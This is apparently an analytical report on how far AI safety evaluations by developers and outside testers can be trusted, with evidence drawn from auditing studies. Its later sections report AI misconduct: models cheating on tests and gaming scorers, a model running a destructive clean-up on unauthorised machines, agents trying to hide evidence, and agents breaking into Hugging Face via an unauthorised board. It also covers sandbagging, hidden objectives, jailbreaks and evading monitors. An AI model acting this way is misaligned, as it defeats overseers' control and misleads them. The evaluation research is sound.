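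 An AI developer that paid into a common fund but still chose its own evaluator couldn't cite the 80% figure in support.

Honest reports also led plants to cut pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for some of the difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Accurate AI evaluations might change developers' behaviour much less if bad results have no consequences.

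Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Experts who knew which side had hired them

Auditors who invent readings presumably know they are doing it. Experts can also be biased towards a client without noticing, and this may be the bigger worry for AI evaluators, since most of them seem to care about getting the answer right.

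Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files. The experts believed they were consulting on a real case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they first received free training on two standard scoring tools and returned three weeks later to score files at $100 each. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Both groups received the same main files.

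Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

The gap was wider on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which leaves more to the expert's judgement, than on the more standardised Static-99. Prosecution experts' checklist scores for the main cases were about three points higher on average. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. Experience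 and specialty didn't predict who was affected. When Murrie asked participants who was most vulnerable to this bias, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, for example, and older experts named younger ones.

The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether both sides shifted or only one did. It also involved only a single short meeting. Members of an internal red team have the same employer and colleagues as the people whose model they test, and often both groups own stock in the company. These ties could plausibly produce a stronger bias, but nobody has tested this.

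Later studies found the effect less reliably. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 people with training in credibility assessment, many of them students, judge a summary of a child abuse case as experts for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Their ratings of the witness's credibility didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the defence's experts gave more weight to points that undermined the statement. Half the participants used a structured method that sets each piece of evidence against every competing explanation, which made no significant difference to the ratings or to the evidence they stressed.

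Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier attempts to remove the bias. In one set of experiments, neither asking people to consider evidence on both sides nor giving them alternative scenarios helped. In another, letters from the two sides produced no allegiance, so there was no bias to remove. Ambiguous evidence may explain some of the variation. McAuliff and Arter randomly assigned specialists in witness suggestibility to different sides and different versions of the evidence, and found allegiance mainly where the evidence was unclear, a result summarized in the title of Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

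So a verifier shouldn't assume that every paid expert is biased by a fixed amount. But two evaluators could give a model the same overall rating while one of them plays down the worrying transcripts in the report, and a verifier who reads only the ratings would miss the difference.

In real cases experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9% would take capital cases from the defence, or from the defence and the court, but not from the prosecution. This group opposed the death penalty most strongly. None would work only for the prosecution, 20% would refuse all capital cases, and 68% would accept them from anyone. The survey measured stated willingness, so it doesn't show that attitudes changed any assessment. It does suggest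 that random assignment to a side, as in Murrie's experiment, leaves out one way real experts come to agree with their clients. People relaxed about AI risk and people alarmed by it may likewise choose different employers.

### Industry funding and research results

Drug research offers far more cases than either experiment, but weaker evidence about causes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

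The review is observational, and companies may simply put their money into products likely to work. They can also choose a weak comparison treatment, which makes a product look good without anyone misreporting a number. On most standard measures of study quality, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and they were better on blinding. A verifier who checked only whether an AI developer had run its tests properly could miss the same kind of problem, because the bias may lie in which tests the developer chose to run.

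Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This evidence is also observational, but because both agencies rated the same companies, the pattern is hard to explain by better companies attracting a particular kind of rater.

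### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An honest auditor is of little use if it can't find the problem. Blind auditing tests measure auditors' sensitivity directly. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known test of this kind in 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents,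 which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways meant to expose its behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not find the objective.

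That fits the idea that deeper access raises sensitivity, but four teams is a tiny sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Three successes out of three also leave the success rate uncertain, since three teams that each had only a 37% chance of success would all succeed about one time in twenty. The teams also differed in their members and methods, as well as their access.

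The test could not measure the false-positive rate, because every team investigated the same flawed model. A team that reported a hidden objective in every model would have had a good chance of looking competent. To measure the rate, some auditors would have to investigate a model with nothing planted in it.

### Newer tests, and AI agents as auditors

Anthropic researchers soon gave the same job to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that an investigator agent found the root cause of the hidden objective in 13% of its runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. A different agent, built to probe models broadly for odd behaviour, found seven of ten planted quirks. These rates are for particular agents and flaws in 2025, and newer models may do much better. They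 still show that detection rates can depend heavily on the effort spent and the kind of flaw.

*AuditBench*, published in early 2026 by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tested agents on a wider set of targets. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which they don't admit to when asked. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator agent did best with tools that needed only inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help once the agent had to decide how to use them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

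This qualifies the lesson from the four teams, because access to a model's internals can help an auditor detect more problems only if the auditor knows how to use it. An evaluator with full access and one week might find less than one with ordinary access and good prompting tools.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, reports a harder test because the auditors faced both flawed and normal models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Testing only the models' outputs failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internals was more promising, but the first team's training could make this give wrong results.

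Further training consistently restored the hidden ability, even with a single correct example of the task. This requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. Training also sometimes improved the normal models, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly conclude that some of them were sandbagging. The method is therefore much better for finding out what a model can do than for showing that it was sandbagging.

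In all these tests, researchers planted the flaws, so they knew there was something to find and what would count as finding it. This limits how far the results apply, because nobody knows whether flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training are easier or harder to detect.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The case for changing how developers choose and pay evaluators is fairly strong. In Gujarat, the same professional firms reported differently when the plant neither chose nor paid them, and in Murrie's experiment a 15-minute meeting was enough to shift trained experts' judgments. Neither result gives a verifier a figure to apply to an AI developer's red team, but they make it unreasonable to rely on an evaluator's good character or sincere belief that it is impartial.

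Refusing a developer's money, as METR does, deals with only part of this. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditors chosen by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, since they want to be chosen again. They say internal auditors have the best access and know the product best, but serve private interests. These are idealised types drawn from the auditing literature, and the paper's comparison of nine industries doesn't measure how well each type works. Their description does match the experiments, in which the conditions that make auditors honest differ from those that make them able to find problems.

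The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller than Gujarat's, which had dozens of competing firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may give auditors better incentives in a concentrated market, but say recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also think longer assignments may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That probably applies to AI developers, because an evaluator can't learn their internal systems in a few days.

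The biggest difference is that there is an agreed way to measure pollution. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same substances with the same equipment and standard procedures, and the law set a limit for each substance. Auditors were still dishonest, but the researchers could detect it and tie auditors' pay to accuracy.

AI safety mostly has nothing comparable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, and note that what these systems can do depends on prompting, connected tools and other parts of their surroundings. If one evaluator finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the second may have been lenient, or it may have used worse prompts. A backcheck that repeated the first evaluator's test could catch invented results, but not a test that was too weak to find the problem. Paying evaluators when their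 results match such a check could reward them for missing the same problems.

Some AI test results are easier to verify than others. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking exercises, someone else can run the same exercises on the same version and compare the scores. Researchers can also plant flaws and check whether evaluators find them, but only flaws they can think of and build. Judging whether a model would pursue a hidden goal after release, or whether a survey of staff supports a low estimate of risk, requires far more interpretation. The forensic experiments suggest that an evaluator's loyalties are most likely to affect judgments of this kind.

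## The same models tested by their developers and by outsiders

In Gujarat, engineering colleges could check a pollution auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Outsiders seldom repeat an AI developer's tests, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often developers' and outsiders' results on the same model disagree.

One obstacle is that the two sides tend to test for different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 developer reports published with new models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, looking for tests of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers reported little on these, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Only developers could say where their training data came from,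 and interviews suggested that they gave such disclosures low priority.

Third-party replication was also one of the 65 criteria that *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) used to rate twelve companies' safety policies. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores cover much besides replication, and they reflect companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

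### GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of mid-2026, allows a closer comparison than most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains the company's own results and its summaries of tests by five named outside organisations. Two of the five also published their own findings. METR (2026) released a report, and Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its main finding. The table covers subjects that both OpenAI and outsiders tested. GPT-5.5 is the previous model.

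| Subject | OpenAI's own result | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.5% correct | SecureBio: 53.5% |
| Hacking ability | "A meaningful step up" | Irregular: level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger; UK AISI: stronger than GPT-5.5 |
| Cheating and overstepping | More serious overstepping than GPT-5.5 | METR: more cheating than any public model it had tested on the same software; UK AISI: slightly less than GPT-5.5 |
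| Reasoning about the test | Slightly more than GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research: much less than GPT-5.5 |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Best attack it found no longer works | UK AISI: new attacks in every round |

The virology scores differ by only two points, a gap that chance alone could easily produce on the 350 SecureBio questions OpenAI used. OpenAI doesn't state that SecureBio ran the same questions. SecureBio also tested different versions of the model, including a "railfree" one, which presumably refuses less, and 53.5% was SecureBio's best result. Even an exact match would mainly confirm that OpenAI had run and marked the test properly, and would be little evidence that it was the right test to use.

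The two evaluators' hacking results are also closer than the wording suggests. Irregular asked the models to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. UK AISI had each model attack a simulated company network ten times. Sol succeeded seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 7% of the time. Both evaluators found Sol ahead, and with samples this small, "slightly stronger" and "a meaningful step up" could easily describe the same improvement.

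### Three answers from one METR test

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. But Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and the answer depended almost entirely on that choice:

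- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and none of these rules is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

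METR published all three values and said that none was a robust measurement. That was the right decision, because any one alone would have misled readers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A verifier therefore shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for METR's conclusion and OpenAI's as though they were independent.

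METR's conclusion is also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for AI self-improvement and a "Critical" level above it. OpenAI placed Sol below High. METR said only that it didn't believe Sol reached Critical, so its report doesn't confirm OpenAI's rating.

OpenAI's own tests of Sol's behaviour mostly agree with METR's. OpenAI took past coding sessions from inside the company and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same points. An automated monitor then classified what they did. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. In one case from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI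 suspects that Sol takes such actions more often partly because it is more persistent.

UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples on hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict METR, because the tasks were different. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats. There may be no general answer to whether Sol cheats more than GPT-5.5.

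METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this misbehaviour. It argued that a company able to detect cheating and concealment would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. The argument is strongest for models that misbehave openly. But in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection. An outside test before release can't settle whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

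### Counting thoughts about the test

Results from OpenAI and Apollo Research seem to conflict on whether Sol reasons about being tested more than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI found slightly more of this reasoning in Sol when both models used the same reasoning effort. Apollo found it in 16% of Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI and Apollo were counting different things. OpenAI counted what it calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. That includes wondering which automated checks its code has to pass. Apollo counted samples in which the model wrote that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model could easily do more metagaming while writing less often that its alignment is being tested. Apollo also found that Sol often guessed wrong about what a test was for,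 and was completely mistaken in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests.

UK AISI's figures were lower again. When it tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research, it saw signs of awareness in 3.2% of ordinary tasks and in 9% of tasks that began with sabotage already under way. A verifier can learn little from any of these percentages without knowing the tasks and the definition of awareness.

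The direction of the change is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work includes the caveat that a lower rate could mean that Sol is less aware of tests, or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. Apollo found no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, and UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted. If Sol recognised both sets of tests and behaved better because of it, both reassuring results could be misleading for the same reason.

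### Attacks on the safeguards

The results on safeguards matter more for deciding whether to release a model. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many such requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its best one let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure for that attack fell to 0%.

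UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's 0% means that one known attack had stopped working, but skilled people could still find others, as UK AISI's testers did. A verifier deciding whether the safeguards would hold needs UK AISI's result and would be badly misled by OpenAI's alone. However, UK AISI's testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its filters. An attacker without that help might need much longer than a few hours.

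OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results in the same system card. The results show that a large internal search can miss attacks that an outside team finds quickly.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

One outside tester can also get two very different scores from the same model, as with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but evaluators measuring dangerous abilities face the same problem of inconsistent scores.

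In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

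| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. Both scores are legitimate, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

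OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%, and many outlets compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The article acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

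OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

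A verifier worried about a dangerous ability should care more about the higher score, obtained with the developer's features, because an attacker with access to those features would use them. A test that leaves them out could wrongly suggest that a model is harmless. This raises a doubt about some outside results on Sol, since Irregular used its own harness. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding tool, which is an easy way for a developer to reduce the problem. We can't infer from the size of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 how much other scores would change.

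### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company used the other's developer API and relaxed some of the filters outside its own models that would have interfered with the tests. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the exercise is still a useful example of testing by a rival.

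*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers couldn't see the models' private reasoning, so they had to leave out tests that depend on it. In the most labour-intensive part, an agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

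Anthropic's researchers found no model from either OpenAI or Anthropic to be "egregiously misaligned", and they rated OpenAI's o3 as well behaved as their own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event, when the set-up encouraged it. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

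OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, and generally worse at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for made-up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall.

Each company had a reason to exaggerate the faults it found in its rival's models, but each also reported that those models beat its own on something important. A verifier can give these favorable findings extra weight because, like an internal team's adverse report, they go against the interest of the company reporting them. The companies may also have had a reason to be polite, since each knew that the other was about to publish results on its models. They exchanged results before publishing, which Bowman and colleagues say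 was to avoid major misunderstandings.

Bias in the tests themselves is easier to demonstrate. OpenAI's prompts for testing how models handle conflicting instructions came from red-teamers who had been attacking OpenAI's own models, which probably gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic's scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, and its researchers warned that the absolute values were not meaningful. Neither company claimed that its comparison was precise.

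Testing by a rival brings in skilled people who use different tests and may look for problems the developer hadn't thought of. But this exercise couldn't show how safe ChatGPT or the Claude app was, because those products can add instructions and filters that the tests left out. The tests were also run after the models' release, and neither company could see the other's internal systems. Competition also makes such access fragile. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results came out, over an alleged breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

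### Why the results differ

When an inside and an outside result disagree, a verifier can look for five causes:

1. Model version. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex users stayed on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the update. Both versions have the same name, and METR's June report can't settle what the August one does.
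2. Elicitation. Testers may use different prompts, harnesses or levels of reasoning effort, as with Astra.
3. Scoring. Testers may define the behaviour differently, as OpenAI and Apollo did, or disagree about what counts as success.
4. Safeguards. With them off, a test measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what a user could get from it. SecureBio tested Sol with the biology filters off, so its scores don't show how much help an ordinary user would get.
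5. Selection. The developer or the evaluator may publish only some of what it found.

Only selection is a matter of honesty, though withholding a result isn't always dishonest. The other four can make two careful and honest testers disagree. But a tester that tries several versions, harnesses or scoring rules and publishes only the result it likes is also practicing selection. METR could have done this by publishing only one of its three time horizons.

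OpenAI was mildly selective in summarising METR's findings on Sol. It linked to METR's full report and said that METR had found an unusually high rate of cheating and didn't consider the result robust. But it left out all three values and METR's warning that fewer visible problems in a later model could be a bad sign. It also added its own, more favourable explanation, that the cheating might partly reflect better instruction-following. Nothing in the summary is false, but a verifier who read only the summary would be less worried than one who read METR's report.

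Apollo Research gives its finding on Sol in a single sentence, while OpenAI's system card gives the figures on test awareness, so the outsider's own account isn't always the fuller one. Apollo does state that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so a verifier knows not to treat the lack of a verdict as a favorable one.

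## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and publish up to August 2026

OpenAI's help may have contributed to UK AISI's quick success against GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Developers mostly set the terms of access, which affect what an evaluator can find and what it can tell a verifier. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluations have tested a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. Evaluators working this way don't see the internal systems in which the developer uses the model.

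Developers' safety policies don't commit them to much more. OpenAI's policy promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies use the phrase "as appropriate".

### The usual terms before a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access the company gives outside testers and the terms they agree to. By default, testers get models that are public or ready for release. If a test requires it, OpenAI may also provide a version with fewer safeguards or let testers read the chain of thought.

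Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' findings from those models, and the terms of the contract. Testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks the research for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The excerpts treat each version of a model separately. If a tester found a problem in an early version and OpenAI changed that version before launch, the tester's results would therefore stay confidential after the launch.

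OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result, though a paid tester may still want OpenAI to hire it again.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

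The developer's approval of the text can be fairly harmless. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. They covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the evaluation came out. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

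METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving communications staff a veto is worrying, since part of their job is to protect the company's image. The team did let METR publish its finding about Sol's cheating. But someone checking the evaluators sees only approved posts, which don't show how often evaluators withhold a criticism because they expect a dispute over it.

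Developers also decide how long tests can last, and this still drew complaints in autumn 2026, after SecureBio's shortened test of Astra.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Testing models just before release misses those a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual releases. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it in May.

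Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their chains of thought. The companies also answered a detailed METR questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR's *Featured Research* lists the report among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation.

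METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts could go into the public report. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but METR gave them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. These terms were an improvement on earlier ones, but METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published a month later, again needed OpenAI's approval.

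Any of the companies could also leave the project before approving the use of its information, and METR had agreed in advance to keep any such exit secret. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR was finding and left.

Second, the companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned such changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, but that these removals didn't meet that threshold.

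METR is unusually frank about how much it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is good editing, but METR attributes these choices to its need for good relationships, so a verifier should assume that the report leans slightly in the companies' favour. That makes its worrying conclusion more credible and its reassuring one somewhat less credible. The report is also of little use for judging which of the four companies is the riskiest.

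METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and tested only part of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning one that gives outsiders access much like an employee's. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the review, and METR again took no payment. Both this review and a later one at OpenAI found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about.

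METR published an account of the review on 26 March, with sensitive details redacted, and discussed some of the findings for the first time in the Frontier Risk Report in May. These findings are strong evidence because they are adverse.

The review is much weaker evidence about anything in which METR found no fault, because one person had only three weeks to test the system. According to Charnock and colleagues, the review covered most of what one would want to know about whether the monitors see what agents do and recognise harmful behaviour. However, METR's later account doesn't mention any test of what happens after an alarm, such as whether a person looks at it in time to prevent harm.

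The results also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their monitoring and the agents it covers. The review was a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. Charnock and colleagues point out that if reviews are voluntary, developers may be keener to invite outsiders when they expect good results. Anthropic got unfavorable results and METR still published them, but this is not evidence about systems that no outsider was invited to test.

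### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the main model involved was a research model it didn't intend to release, so it would probably never have gone through ordinary pre-release testing.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

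OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to carry out the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July and at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance and didn't check its claims.

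The extra visits made a large difference. During the first two, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was poorly suited to estimating how many agents used the board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, from agents that had interacted with the board in any way. The investigators learned only on that visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was usually the name of one of the agents. They couldn't repeat some of their earlier experiments on the fuller data.

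OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had an interest in the answer because it could shift some of the blame to the exercises. But the question was fair, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

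The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. A regulator would probably want answers to these questions most.

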